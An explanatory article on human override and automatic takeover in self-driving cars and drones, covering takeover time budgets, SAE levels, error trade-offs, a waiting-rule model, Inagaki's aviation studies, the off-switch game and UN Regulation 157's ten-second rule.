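# Human override and automatic takeover in emergencies with self-driving vehicles and drones

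## Who can take control from whom, and four ways to get it wrong

Automated cars and drones share control with a person, who may be in the driver's seat, in a field with a radio controller or in an office hundreds of kilometres away. When something goes wrong, either the person or the machine may have to take over from the other. An override is a human input that takes priority over what the automated system is doing. In an automatic takeover, the system acts without, or against, the person who was in control or who should have taken control when the system signalled. Designers and regulators have to decide beforehand which side prevails and how long it waits for the other.

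A car is driving itself along a motorway at 90 km/h while the person behind the wheel watches a film. Snow begins to fall too thickly for the car's sensors. (The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* lists a snowstorm and the approaching end of the motorway among the ordinary reasons for a handover.) The car sounds a chime and lights a warning to signal that the person must take control. This signal is called a takeover request. The time budget is how long the system allows between the request and the point at which it reaches its limit or acts alone. If the person does nothing, what should the car do after 3 seconds, after 10 and after 30?

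After 3 seconds the car has gone 75 metres, and the driver's silence is still almost uninformative. Takeover time is the time from the request to the person's first deliberate control input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 520 cases with an average across studies of 2.72 seconds, so many capable drivers would still be putting the film away. After 10 seconds and 250 metres there is more reason to worry, but the study averages in that meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and a slow minority of drivers typically needs much longer than the mean. If the car stops at this point, it will sometimes do so when the driver was about to steer. After 30 seconds and 750 metres the likeliest explanations are sleep, illness or an empty seat, but by then the car has driven for half a minute in snow beyond its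 limits.

### Who must respond when the system fails

Manufacturers and regulators classify driving automation by a scale that SAE International, an engineering association, publishes with the standards body ISO. The scale, set out in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Only Levels 2, 3 and 4 matter much in emergencies, and they differ in who has to respond when the automation fails.

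At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but the person is still the driver and has to notice trouble without being alerted. According to SAE's list of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a Level 2 system disengages immediately when the driver wants it to. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person becomes the fallback user, who must be ready to drive when the system issues a request. The fallback user doesn't have to watch the road, but must also react to a failure of the vehicle itself that affects the driving. At Level 4 the system has to handle problems even if nobody responds to a request.

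Level 3 is awkward because a system may be good at driving without being able to get itself out of trouble, a distinction that SAE drew early. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an edition since replaced, expected a Level 3 system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the person to take over. The person would then bring the car to a safe state if that seemed necessary. "Several seconds" covers the 3-second mark in the snowstorm, may or may not cover the 10-second mark, and surely does not cover 30. In an example from the 2021 taxonomy, if the fallback user fails to act, the car resorts to a "failure mitigation strategy, such as stop-in-lane". The general term for what a vehicle does by itself when nobody responds, usually slowing to a stop, is a minimal risk manoeuvre. It is only the least bad option left, since a car that stops in a motorway lane in falling snow may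 well be hit from behind.

The ISO/SAE levels also define a person's role by what the design expects of them, whatever they actually do, so a driver who stops paying attention with cruise control on is still the driver. By the same logic, a fallback user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback user. The levels don't settle who may overrule whom, either. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation describes Level 4 as automation in which the driver is "not allowed to intervene". The SAE wording in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* is weaker, stating that the system copes "even if a human driver does not respond appropriately". Under that wording, the driver doesn't have to take over but isn't barred from doing so.

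The ISO/SAE scale excludes automatic takeovers by emergency braking and stability control, because these systems act only for a moment and do not change who is driving. A car classed as having no driving automation can therefore still brake against its driver's wishes.

When a vehicle has nobody on board to respond, the person who helps it must do so remotely. The British standards body BSI (2023) defines remote driving as driving in real time from beyond line of sight, and gives the remote driver authority to overrule the automated system's steering and speed. It defines remote assistance as occasional information or advice from a distant person while the vehicle continues to drive itself. European Union law makes a similar distinction. According to the French transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024), EU Regulation 2022/1426 provides for a "remote intervention operator" who may take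 on certain tasks from a distance but may not drive. United Nations terminology is less settled. According to an April 2026 submission listed by the regulatory tracker GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a draft UN regulation on automated driving contains 19 references to remote functions but defines only one of them, remote termination.

A remote agent's advice can have much the same effect as taking control. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, the car sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. The agent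 did not steer the car, but the reply ended a stop that Texas law required, so it was for practical purposes an override. There was no crash, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and the board has yet to determine a probable cause.

Drone pilots send commands remotely by radio. Lost link means that this connection has been absent for longer than a set time. The drone then carries out its failsafe, an automatic action such as flying home or landing, which the operator can often choose before take-off. A geofence is a boundary stored in software that triggers a warning or stops the vehicle from crossing. The term is also used for cars. ISO/SAE's example of a Level 4 feature drives only inside a geofenced city centre.

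### What silence means

Undersea robots raised the question of the unanswered machine long before cars did. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a scale of ten steps from human control to full automation. Three neighbouring steps, from the middle of the scale, cover most emergency rules for cars and drones:

- Approval: the machine selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves.
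- Veto: the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the person stops it in time.
- Report: the machine acts and informs the person afterwards.

Suppose the car in the snow proposes to stop on the hard shoulder and gives its driver 10 seconds to reply, but the driver is unconscious. Under approval, the system treats 10 seconds of silence as a refusal, and the car carries on into the snow. Under veto, the system treats the silence as consent, and the car stops. Under report, the car stops at once and puts a message on the screen. The driver's silence doesn't affect the outcome, but a driver who was awake and knew of a better place to stop would have had no chance to object.

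The time limit only sets when silence counts as an answer, so the designer also has to choose whether silence means yes or no. A veto rule, under which the system acts unless the person objects, suits cases where the person may be incapacitated and doing nothing is dangerous. When the proposed action is itself the danger, such as cutting a drone's motors over a crowd, it is more suitable to require the person's approval before the system acts.

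The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text of its draft regulation on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, so a government that does not reply has in effect agreed to it.

A takeover request is harder to place on the scale, because the system is offering control to the person instead of proposing an action. If nobody answers, the system can disengage when the time budget runs out, as if the person had accepted the wheel. The takeover timeline that Liang and colleagues draw follows this sequence, from the request to the end of the budget to disengagement. Alternatively, the system can take silence as a sign that nobody is there and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. Existing UN rules for motorway systems require this, ordinarily after a wait of ten seconds. In documents that GlobalAutoRegs lists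 for 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council propose that a system with too little time for a handover should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition instead of starting the procedure for switching itself off.

Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist, objects to using a single scale. Sheridan and Verplank's ten steps imply that more automation always means less human control, whereas he treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim for a lot of both. Cars partly support his view, since a car can do all of the driving and still yield as soon as someone presses the brake. But his point concerns the machine as a whole, while an emergency rule concerns a single decision, such as whether to stop now, and someone still has to specify what happens if nobody responds. Forty years after the ten-step scale, Sheridan (2018) criticised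 Level 3 in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition* and analysed ways of improving it.

### The four errors

Whatever rule a designer picks, it can fail in four ways.

| Error | What goes wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| False takeover | The system takes control although the person was coping or would have coped | A driver has seen the slow lorry ahead and is about to change lane, and the car brakes hard by itself |
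| Missed takeover | The system leaves control with a person who could not cope | A driver dozes off; the car chimes, then switches off its steering and drifts out of the lane |
| Wrong override | The person takes control, or gives a command, and makes the outcome worse | A chime startles the driver, who wrenches the wheel while the car is already braking safely |
| Blocked override | The system refuses or weakens a human command that would have been right | A drone pilot steers away from a low helicopter, and the drone halts at a geofence |

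Tightening a rule against one error usually increases another, because the system has to act on a signal that could come from a person in trouble or a person who is fine. Suppose the maker of the motorway car cuts the time budget from 10 seconds to 3. Sleeping drivers get help sooner, so missed takeovers fall. But the system can't tell a sleeping driver from one who is still reaching for the wheel, as many are at 3 seconds, so false takeovers rise. Wrong overrides may rise too, since the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed link tight budgets to fast but poor takeovers, in which drivers tend to overreact.

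A budget can also be too long. Liang and colleagues describe the relation as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve once the budget exceeds the time the driver needs, then get worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. Long budgets can make drivers less alert, and a driver who receives a request well before any visible danger may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

Thresholds for human input work similarly. If the lightest touch on the wheel disengages automated steering, a bump from a knee will too. Requiring more force prevents these accidental overrides, but a frail driver who sees a cyclist may then be unable to turn the car.

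Better information can reduce the risk of both acting too early and waiting too long. For example, a camera that detects closed eyes lets the system act early when the driver is asleep and wait when the driver is awake. Liang and colleagues propose a similar approach, a time budget equal to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer, though they say it needs further investigation. It also helps if the car slows down while it waits, since a mistake in either direction then happens at lower speed. Even with these improvements, designers still have to choose which error to prefer, based on how much harm each would do in a given location. An unnecessary stop does little harm in a car park but can kill someone on a motorway.

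Some of the four errors leave more evidence than others. A missed takeover tends to end in a crash, which is then investigated. A false takeover often ends with an annoyed driver and no record. Calling it false also requires claiming that the driver would have coped without it, which nobody observed. Anyone who sets rules from accident files alone will therefore see too few false takeovers and will favour machines that step in early.

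### Safety and security

Safety here means protection from accidents caused by bad weather, broken parts, or honest mistakes by a person or a program. Security means protection from hostile commands meant to make the vehicle do the wrong thing. The table lists the four errors as safety errors, but an attacker can cause every one of them deliberately.

An override channel gives certain commands priority over the machine's own behaviour. BSI's remote driver can overrule the automated system, which makes the role useful when the automation has gone wrong. But the vehicle carries out any command that passes its checks, so an impostor whose message passes has the same power as the rightful operator, including the power to overrule a system that was behaving correctly. An attacker would have to be in the car to press the brake pedal, but could send commands over a radio link from elsewhere. Remote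 operation cannot do without such a link. *Research Needs in Teleoperation*, a German technical report, counts the connection between vehicle and workstation as a defining part of remote operation.

Police officers and other people directing traffic also have a claim to command the vehicle. A British proposal of April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have automated cars respond to instructions from "road safety agents" to pull over or give way, and would let manufacturers permit an agent to drive. The instructions might arrive as lights, sirens, spoken messages or written signs. An automated car needs some way to judge, as a human driver can, whether the person signalling is really a police officer, and many of these signals are easy to imitate.

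Stricter checks improve security but reduce safety somewhat. Each extra password or confirmation hinders impostors, but it also delays the real operator and occasionally locks them out, which is a blocked override. Removing the channel would stop impostors permanently, but then nobody could correct the machine from outside. Checks on messages also do nothing against an attacker who jams the link without sending a message. Jamming prevents the vehicle from acting under an approval rule, but under a veto rule it prevents the operator from objecting, so the action goes ahead.

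## How long a system should wait for a person

An emergency rule that takes effect when a person doesn't respond must specify how many seconds to wait. Experiments can measure how quickly drivers respond and how well they drive afterwards, but those results alone don't determine the right time limit. It also depends on what the car can still do by itself and on how much harm would come from giving up on the driver too early or too late.

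### How quickly drivers respond

Researchers first have to decide what counts as a response. A hand returning to the wheel is easy to detect, but it is close to a reflex, and its timing hardly varies between situations. In their 2026 review of 100 articles, Liang and colleagues therefore measure response time up to the first conscious input, which experimenters usually define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10%. A designer who measured only until the driver's hands returned to the wheel would allow too little time, because the driver would not yet have worked out what was happening.

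The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, is a poor basis for a time limit. It is a mean of study means, so it does not show how much individual drivers differ. Some drivers typically take much longer than most, and a limit set at the mean would expire before a large share of healthy drivers had taken over.

Liang and colleagues count 23 factors that affect takeover time, and traffic is one of the clearer ones. Körber and colleagues (2016) found that young drivers with nothing else to do took over in 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either case. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that adding vibration to a visual warning cut response time from 2.42 to 1.88 seconds for people watching a video. The evidence on age is mixed. Körber and colleagues found no significant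 difference, while Li and colleagues (2018) found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds, compared with 3.61 for younger ones.

Even with all of this information about the situation, a car could not predict precisely how long a particular person would take to respond. In the dense-traffic group just mentioned, the standard deviation was 1.17 seconds, more than the 0.94 seconds that dense traffic added to the average.

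Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. When Wu and colleagues (2024) gave drivers 3 seconds to take over, they took 2.07 seconds on average, and when given 11 seconds, they took 3.47. A takeover time measured under one time limit therefore doesn't apply to another, and a manufacturer that gives drivers more time should expect slower responses as well as better ones.

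Results from real roads differ from those in the laboratory. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds from these data, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. This doesn't show that real drivers need less time than the simulators suggest. Test drivers are supposed to watch the road, and if these drivers did, their times are a poor guide to how long someone watching a film would need.

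### Budgets and buffers

Experimenters most often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. Gold and colleagues (2013), whom most of the later experiments cite for this figure, noted that drivers with 7 seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. The studies in the review's overview of time budgets recommend from 5 to 15 seconds.

Researchers disagree partly about what makes a takeover good. Wan and Wu (2018) tested six time budgets between 3 and 60 seconds and accepted 10 seconds, because they wanted takeovers to be efficient as well as safe. Yin and Pan (2020) went by the preferences of elderly participants, who favoured 45 seconds over 15. Researchers also disagree about how to measure safety. Gold and colleagues (2016) treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but Radlmayr and colleagues (2018) objected that drivers often achieve it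 by braking abruptly. On a busy motorway, abrupt braking may endanger the car behind instead.

How long a system should wait also depends partly on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found that 7 seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times in these studies from the recommended budgets. They call the remainder the takeover buffer, which is the time a driver has left to steer or brake after the first conscious input. The buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, and the mean takeover time was 2.65 seconds. By this measure, noticing the request and responding to it takes less than a third of the recommended budget, and the rest is for avoiding the hazard.

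The figure of 6.00 seconds is less certain than it looks. It is based on ten studies, and it falls to about 5.3 without the one that recommended 15 seconds. In eight of the eleven studies in the overview, the researchers recommended a budget at least as long as the longest they had tried. Several of these studies compared only two budgets and preferred the longer one. Such experiments can show that 4 seconds is too short without showing that 7 is enough.

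*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) examined the buffer directly. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The task was to press a button when a blue box returned to an earlier position. Between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation took over, three beeps and a message on the windscreen signalled the drivers to take control and change lanes to get round a crash 7 seconds ahead. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of memory-task difficulty, and said after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked.

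Nobody crashed, but heavier traffic made drivers brake harder, steer more sharply, come closer to a collision and feel less safe. Harder memory tasks also brought drivers closer to a collision and made them feel more at risk, but had no significant effect on how hard they braked or steered. Outcomes were best when 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver's first conscious input. Drivers who finished their evasive manoeuvre less than a second after that input tended to have rushed it or overreacted.

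However, the length of the buffer depended on how quickly the driver responded. Every request came 7 seconds before the obstacle, so a driver with a 5-second buffer had responded within 2 seconds. People who respond quickly may also be more alert or skilful, and might have driven well with less time. The result fits the 5 to 6 seconds in the review, but it doesn't show that a longer buffer would make a slow driver perform as well as a quick one.

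The drivers' own preferences favor longer budgets. The researchers fitted a line to the answers and estimated that a driver who took 2 seconds to respond would want a budget of about 7.9 seconds, and one who took 5 seconds would want about 10.4. They also used the answers to set their adaptive budget at the predicted takeover time plus 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and plus 5.30 seconds if it is more. Compared with what drivers said they wanted, these budgets had an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget.

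The step at 3 seconds is odd, since a driver whose predicted time rose from 3.0 to 3.1 seconds would lose almost a second of budget. The step would be easy to smooth out, but no participant experienced an adaptive budget, which is a bigger gap in the evidence.

A car that adjusted how long it gives drivers to take over would also need to recognise when they are tired. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which fatigued drivers, given a fixed 5 seconds to take over, braked harder than alert drivers, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing. A system that checks only whether somebody has touched the controls would count these takeovers as successes.

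### What simulators leave out

Simulators are the only responsible place to test very short time budgets, because on a real road some of the participants would crash. But people in a simulator know that they can't be hurt. In the Delft experiment they also knew that a request was coming within a minute, and they had just practised for ten minutes. A commuter who has been reading for an hour and has not heard a takeover request for months has neither that warning nor that recent practice.

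Simulator studies also leave out the people for whom the time limit matters most, such as drivers having a stroke. When every participant responds, the data show how slow healthy people can be, but not how many drivers will never respond. A designer needs both numbers, because a driver who hasn't responded yet could be slow or could be unable to respond.

### A rule for when to stop waiting

Suppose that t seconds have passed since the request and the driver has done nothing. The car can begin its minimal risk manoeuvre now or wait a moment longer. The better choice depends on five quantities:

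- h(t) is the rate at which a still-silent person responds. If h(t) is 0.5 per second, about 5% of those who are silent now will respond within the next tenth of a second.
- e(t) is the chance that the automatic manoeuvre fails if the car begins it at time t.
- S is the cost of that failure.
- w is the chance that the person responds but does the wrong thing.
- H is the cost of the person's mistake.

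If the car acts now, the expected cost is e(t)S. Suppose instead that it waits for a very short time dt. With probability h(t)dt the person responds, and the expected cost becomes wH. Otherwise the car begins the manoeuvre at the end of the interval, when the chance of failure has grown to e(t) + e′(t)dt, where e′(t) is the rate of growth. Weighting each cost by its probability and ignoring terms in dt², which are negligible, gives

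expected cost of waiting = e(t)S + {e′(t)S − h(t)[e(t)S − wH]}dt

Waiting is cheaper than acting when the part in curly brackets is negative. The car should therefore keep waiting while

**h(t)[e(t)S − wH] > e′(t)S**

The left side is the benefit of waiting one more second, which is the rate at which people respond multiplied by how much better a human response is than the automatic manoeuvre. The right side is the extra risk from starting the manoeuvre later. If the person's likely mistakes would do more harm than the manoeuvre's likely failures, the square bracket is negative, and waiting can reduce risk only if the delay itself makes the manoeuvre safer.

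The rule depends on several simplifying assumptions:

- A successful automatic stop costs nothing. In reality it delays people and endangers the traffic behind. If every stop has a cost C, then C is added inside the square bracket and the car should wait longer.
- The person cannot help once the manoeuvre has begun. If a driver can still take over during the stop, starting early is less of a commitment and the car can afford to begin sooner.
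- The chance of a human mistake, w, stays the same. In fact a driver who responds late has less time to act well, so w probably rises as the car nears the obstacle.
- Silence is the car's only evidence. A camera that showed closed eyes would lower h(t) immediately.

The rule also compares acting now only with acting a moment later. Right after the request, h(t) is close to zero because nobody can respond that fast, so the rule could make the car act immediately even though most drivers would respond two seconds later. A designer should therefore apply the rule only once h(t) has peaked, and compare the total expected harm of waiting until then with that of acting at once.

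### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are assumed. Healthy drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which is right-skewed, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a sigma of 0.6. The mean is therefore about 3.0 seconds, slightly longer than the average in the meta-analysis. The other 2% of drivers are incapacitated and will never respond. The car is travelling at 130 km/h.

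| Seconds since the request | Share of all drivers still silent | Chance that a silent driver is incapacitated | h(t), per second | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39% | 5% | 0.53 | 108 m |
| 5 | 14% | 14% | 0.47 | 181 m |
| 7 | 6% | 32% | 0.34 | 253 m |
| 10 | 3% | 66% | 0.15 | 361 m |
| 15 | 2% | 94% | 0.02 | 542 m |

Among 10,000 drivers, 200 would be incapacitated and 9,800 healthy. After 10 seconds, about 1% of the healthy drivers, or 102 people, would still not have responded. The silent group would then contain 302 people, 200 of them incapacitated, which gives the 66%. At 5 seconds, the group would contain the same 200 people and more than 1,200 healthy drivers who are merely slow.

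Choosing when the car should act also requires an estimate of how often the manoeuvre fails. Suppose it fails 1% of the time if the car begins at once, and each second of delay adds 0.2 percentage points. Suppose also that a responding driver makes a serious mistake 0.5% of the time, and that both kinds of failure are equally bad. At 5 seconds, the driver has a 0.47 chance of responding in the next second, so waiting that long reduces the risk by 0.47 × (2.0% − 0.5%), or about 0.7 percentage points. This is well above the 0.2 points that the delay adds. At 10 seconds the benefit has fallen to 0.37 points. Just after 12 seconds it drops below 0.2 points, and the car should then act.

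If drivers make serious mistakes 2% of the time instead of 0.5%, the inequality never holds, and the car should begin the manoeuvre at once. This change in w cuts the right wait from 12 seconds to zero, but takeover experiments rarely report w. They report braking, steering and time to collision, so someone has to judge how often such behaviour would have ended badly.

The result also changes if there is an obstacle, such as a stationary lorry 7 seconds ahead, which at 130 km/h is 253 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 109 metres to stop, so it must begin within 4 seconds. After that, e(t) climbs steeply and no plausible h(t) justifies waiting. At 4 seconds, some 23% of drivers have still not responded, and more than nine in ten of them are healthy. The car should brake anyway, even though it is probably taking over from someone who was about to act. Stepping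 in does not require a minimum probability that the driver is incapacitated.

In a milder situation, such as thickening fog, the car can slow down while it waits. If slowing down keeps e(t) from rising, waiting does almost no harm, and the car can keep waiting for as long as a person's response would be an improvement.

### Rare emergencies and frequent false alarms

The table depends heavily on the assumption that 2% of drivers are incapacitated. If the figure were 0.1%, a driver still silent after 10 seconds would have only a 9% chance of being incapacitated, instead of 66%. Real medical emergencies at the wheel are rare, so most of the alarms from a system designed to detect them will be false.

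Suppose a monitor that watches for signs that the driver has collapsed never misses a real emergency and triggers falsely once in 1,000 hours of driving. Someone who drives 300 hours a year would see a false trigger about once every three years. But if a real emergency occurs only once in a million hours, the monitor would trigger falsely about 1,000 times for each real emergency. If cars stopped on the motorway at every trigger, they would make about 1,000 unnecessary stops for each person they helped.

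The monitor could instead trigger a takeover request and stop the car only if the driver doesn't respond within 10 seconds. If healthy drivers miss 1% of requests, they will touch the wheel in time after 990 of the 1,000 false triggers, leaving about ten unnecessary stops for each real emergency. Stopping is then worthwhile if an unnecessary stop does, on average, less than a tenth of the harm that a stop prevents when the driver has collapsed. Without the request, the limit would be a thousandth.

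Extending the wait to 15 seconds would further reduce unnecessary stops, to between one and two per emergency, since on the assumed lognormal curve only 0.14% of healthy drivers take that long to respond. But at 130 km/h, a driver who has collapsed would travel another 181 metres before the car begins to stop.

This calculation optimistically assumes that false triggers and missed requests are unrelated. A slumped driver wearing sunglasses and earphones may well set off the monitor and then miss the chime. If healthy drivers in that state miss 10% of requests, the system makes a hundred unnecessary stops per emergency instead of ten. Adding a different kind of signal, such as a vibrating seat or a tug on the belt, would probably help more than sounding the same chime for a few extra seconds.

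### Aborted take-offs

Airline pilots have much less time when an engine fails during the take-off run. The standard rule relies on a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. The pilot should abort the take-off if the aircraft is below V1, and otherwise take off on the remaining power and make an emergency landing. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide and begin to stop.

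Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor may raise a false alert, and the pilot may misjudge the situation or hesitate without reaching any view. Misjudgment is possible because a burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure. Wrong and late decisions both cause losses, which depend on the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss after an alert with the pilot in charge and with the computer in charge.

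Whether the pilot or the computer should decide depends on how close the aircraft's speed is to V1. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Just below it, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, the choice depends on the details. Inagaki wrote in the original 2000 paper that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to the pilot.

The waiting rule gives a similar result. At low speed there is plenty of runway left, so a second of hesitation does little harm and the pilot may catch a false alert. Near V1, the same second can turn a safe stop into an overrun, so e′(t) becomes very large and outweighs the benefit of waiting. The right response depends on how much runway is left, so it can differ between two alerts even if the pilots are equally slow.

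Inagaki's proof holds for his model, but an aircraft maker would still have to estimate the error rates and costs. The proof also doesn't show that automation is better in general, because the computer relies on a sensor that may be wrong.

Inagaki also looked for a way to leave the decision with the pilot throughout, and concluded that this would require a different display. An "Engine failure" alert means the pilot should abort the takeoff before V1 but continue it after V1, so the pilot has to interpret the alert under extreme time pressure. Inagaki proposed adding the word "Go" or "Abort". When he tested the idea with Takae and Moray in 1999, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority moved between pilot and computer.

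Waiting for the person to ask for help is unreliable. In experiments by Harris, Hancock and Arthur (1993), which Inagaki cites, tired participants were less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to. Rouse (1988) offered the explanation that someone with enough spare attention to instruct a machine could probably do the task without it.

In one of the simulations in his chapter, Inagaki and two colleagues compared the approval, veto and report rules from Sheridan and Verplank's scale for responding to a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. The emergency procedure took the least time on average under the veto rule, but the operators' mental workload was lowest under the report rule.

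These results conflict with a widely held principle that the human must always have final authority over the automation. Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, had already argued against applying it in every case, using an analysis that allowed for operators who distrust the warning system. The false alarms described above are likely to cause such distrust, because people who have heard many of them respond more slowly to the next alarm, or not at all. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, call the principle's correctness "context dependent".

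The case for automatic takeover may be stronger for cars than for airliners. Inagaki (2005), in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, points out that a car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before impact, while an aircraft's warning of high ground comes 20 to 30 seconds ahead. Private drivers also lack airline pilots' continual training. A car can usually stop at the side of the road, so a mistaken takeover is less serious than it would be in the air.

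### Deferring to a fallible person

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine should defer to a person, assuming that waiting does no harm and the person always answers. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a person switch it off. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person. If the person always chooses correctly, announcing the plan is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But people make mistakes. If the robot's estimate of the action's value has mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C), where E[π′] measures how closely the person's choices follow the action's true value and Pr(C) is the chance that the person reverses the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore better when the robot is unsure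 and the person's choices are informative, and worse when the robot is confident and the person chooses almost at random. For example, a car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, proved that a robot that works out what an imperfect person wants can outperform one that obeys every order, but the proof assumes that the robot's model of the person is right. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out things the person cared about could do worse than a blindly obedient one, and they recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. A driver who grabs the wheel, for instance, may have seen something that the car has no sensor for. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot could detect gaps in its model by obeying a person's early orders and checking how often the model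 would have agreed. Their test used ten orders for this, and few drivers will ever give a car that many emergency commands.

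## The ten-second rule for cars that drive themselves on motorways

The best moment to stop waiting for a driver to take over varies with the speed, the road and the person, but a regulation has to set limits that every manufacturer can build to. For cars that drive themselves on motorways, governments have settled on a wait of at least ten seconds, set out in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The regulation sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems with a fallback user in the driver's seat.

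The original regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself during a minimal risk manoeuvre. At any speed, the driver can switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and opposing directions of traffic are physically separated.

### What starts the clock

The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, paragraph 5.4.2.1 requires the car to issue the demand early enough to stop before that point if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit, because the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared.

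Paragraph 5.4.2.2 requires the car to issue a request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or bad weather like the snowstorm described at the start. Paragraph 5.4.2.3 also requires an immediate request after any failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

Under paragraph 6.1.2, the car must also issue a request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or is out of the seat for more than a second.

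Detecting a driver who is in the seat but unable to drive takes longer. Under paragraph 6.1.3.1, the driver counts as unavailable unless at least two signs of availability have appeared in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a conscious head or body movement, or an input to the driving controls. Once the driver counts as unavailable, the car must immediately give a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

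Suppose a driver passes out just after showing two of these signs. A car that used all the time the regulation allows would take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds and wait another 10. Its minimal risk manoeuvre would begin 55 seconds after the driver collapsed, almost 2 kilometres down the road at 130 km/h. The car would drive itself normally throughout, so the delay would not necessarily endanger anyone else, but it would postpone medical help. A manufacturer can make the car react much sooner, since the same paragraph allows the system to classify the driver as unavailable at any time.

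### From the request to a standstill

The table covers a car whose driver never responds, assuming that the car holds 130 km/h for the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared.

| Seconds since the request | What the car does | Paragraph | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, turns off films and other entertainment on its own screens, and keeps driving | 5.4.3, 6.1.4, 6.4.1 | 0 m |
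| 4 at the latest | Strengthens the warning, which must now include something the driver can feel | 5.4.3.2, 6.4.1 | 144 m |
| 10 at the earliest | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and turns on the hazard lights | 5.4.4.1, 5.5.2 | 361 m |
| 13 | May normally begin changing lanes to reach a safer stopping place | 5.2.6.5.2.3 | 451 m |
| 19 | Comes to a standstill and switches the system off | 5.5.1, 5.5.4 | 524 m |

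Ten seconds is a minimum. Paragraph 5.4.4.1 sets no maximum, so a car that can still drive safely may wait longer. Paragraph 5.5.2 requires the car to aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared, but allows harder braking after a severe failure and for very short periods, for example to jolt the driver into responding.

Paragraph 5.4.3 requires the car to keep driving during the ten seconds after it issues a takeover request, and allows it to slow down. The wait would otherwise be dangerous, because the car can travel much farther in that time than its sensors have to reach. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres in ten seconds, but the regulation requires its sensors to detect obstacles only 150 metres ahead. A stationary lorry could therefore come into range about six seconds after the request begins, and the car must still stop behind it. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 metres per second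 squared takes about 130 metres, which leaves the system roughly half a second to react.

If gentler braking cannot prevent a collision, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre under paragraph 5.3 and may brake as hard as it can or swerve. It doesn't have to issue a request or wait first. The manoeuvre doesn't end automated driving, which continues once the danger has passed.

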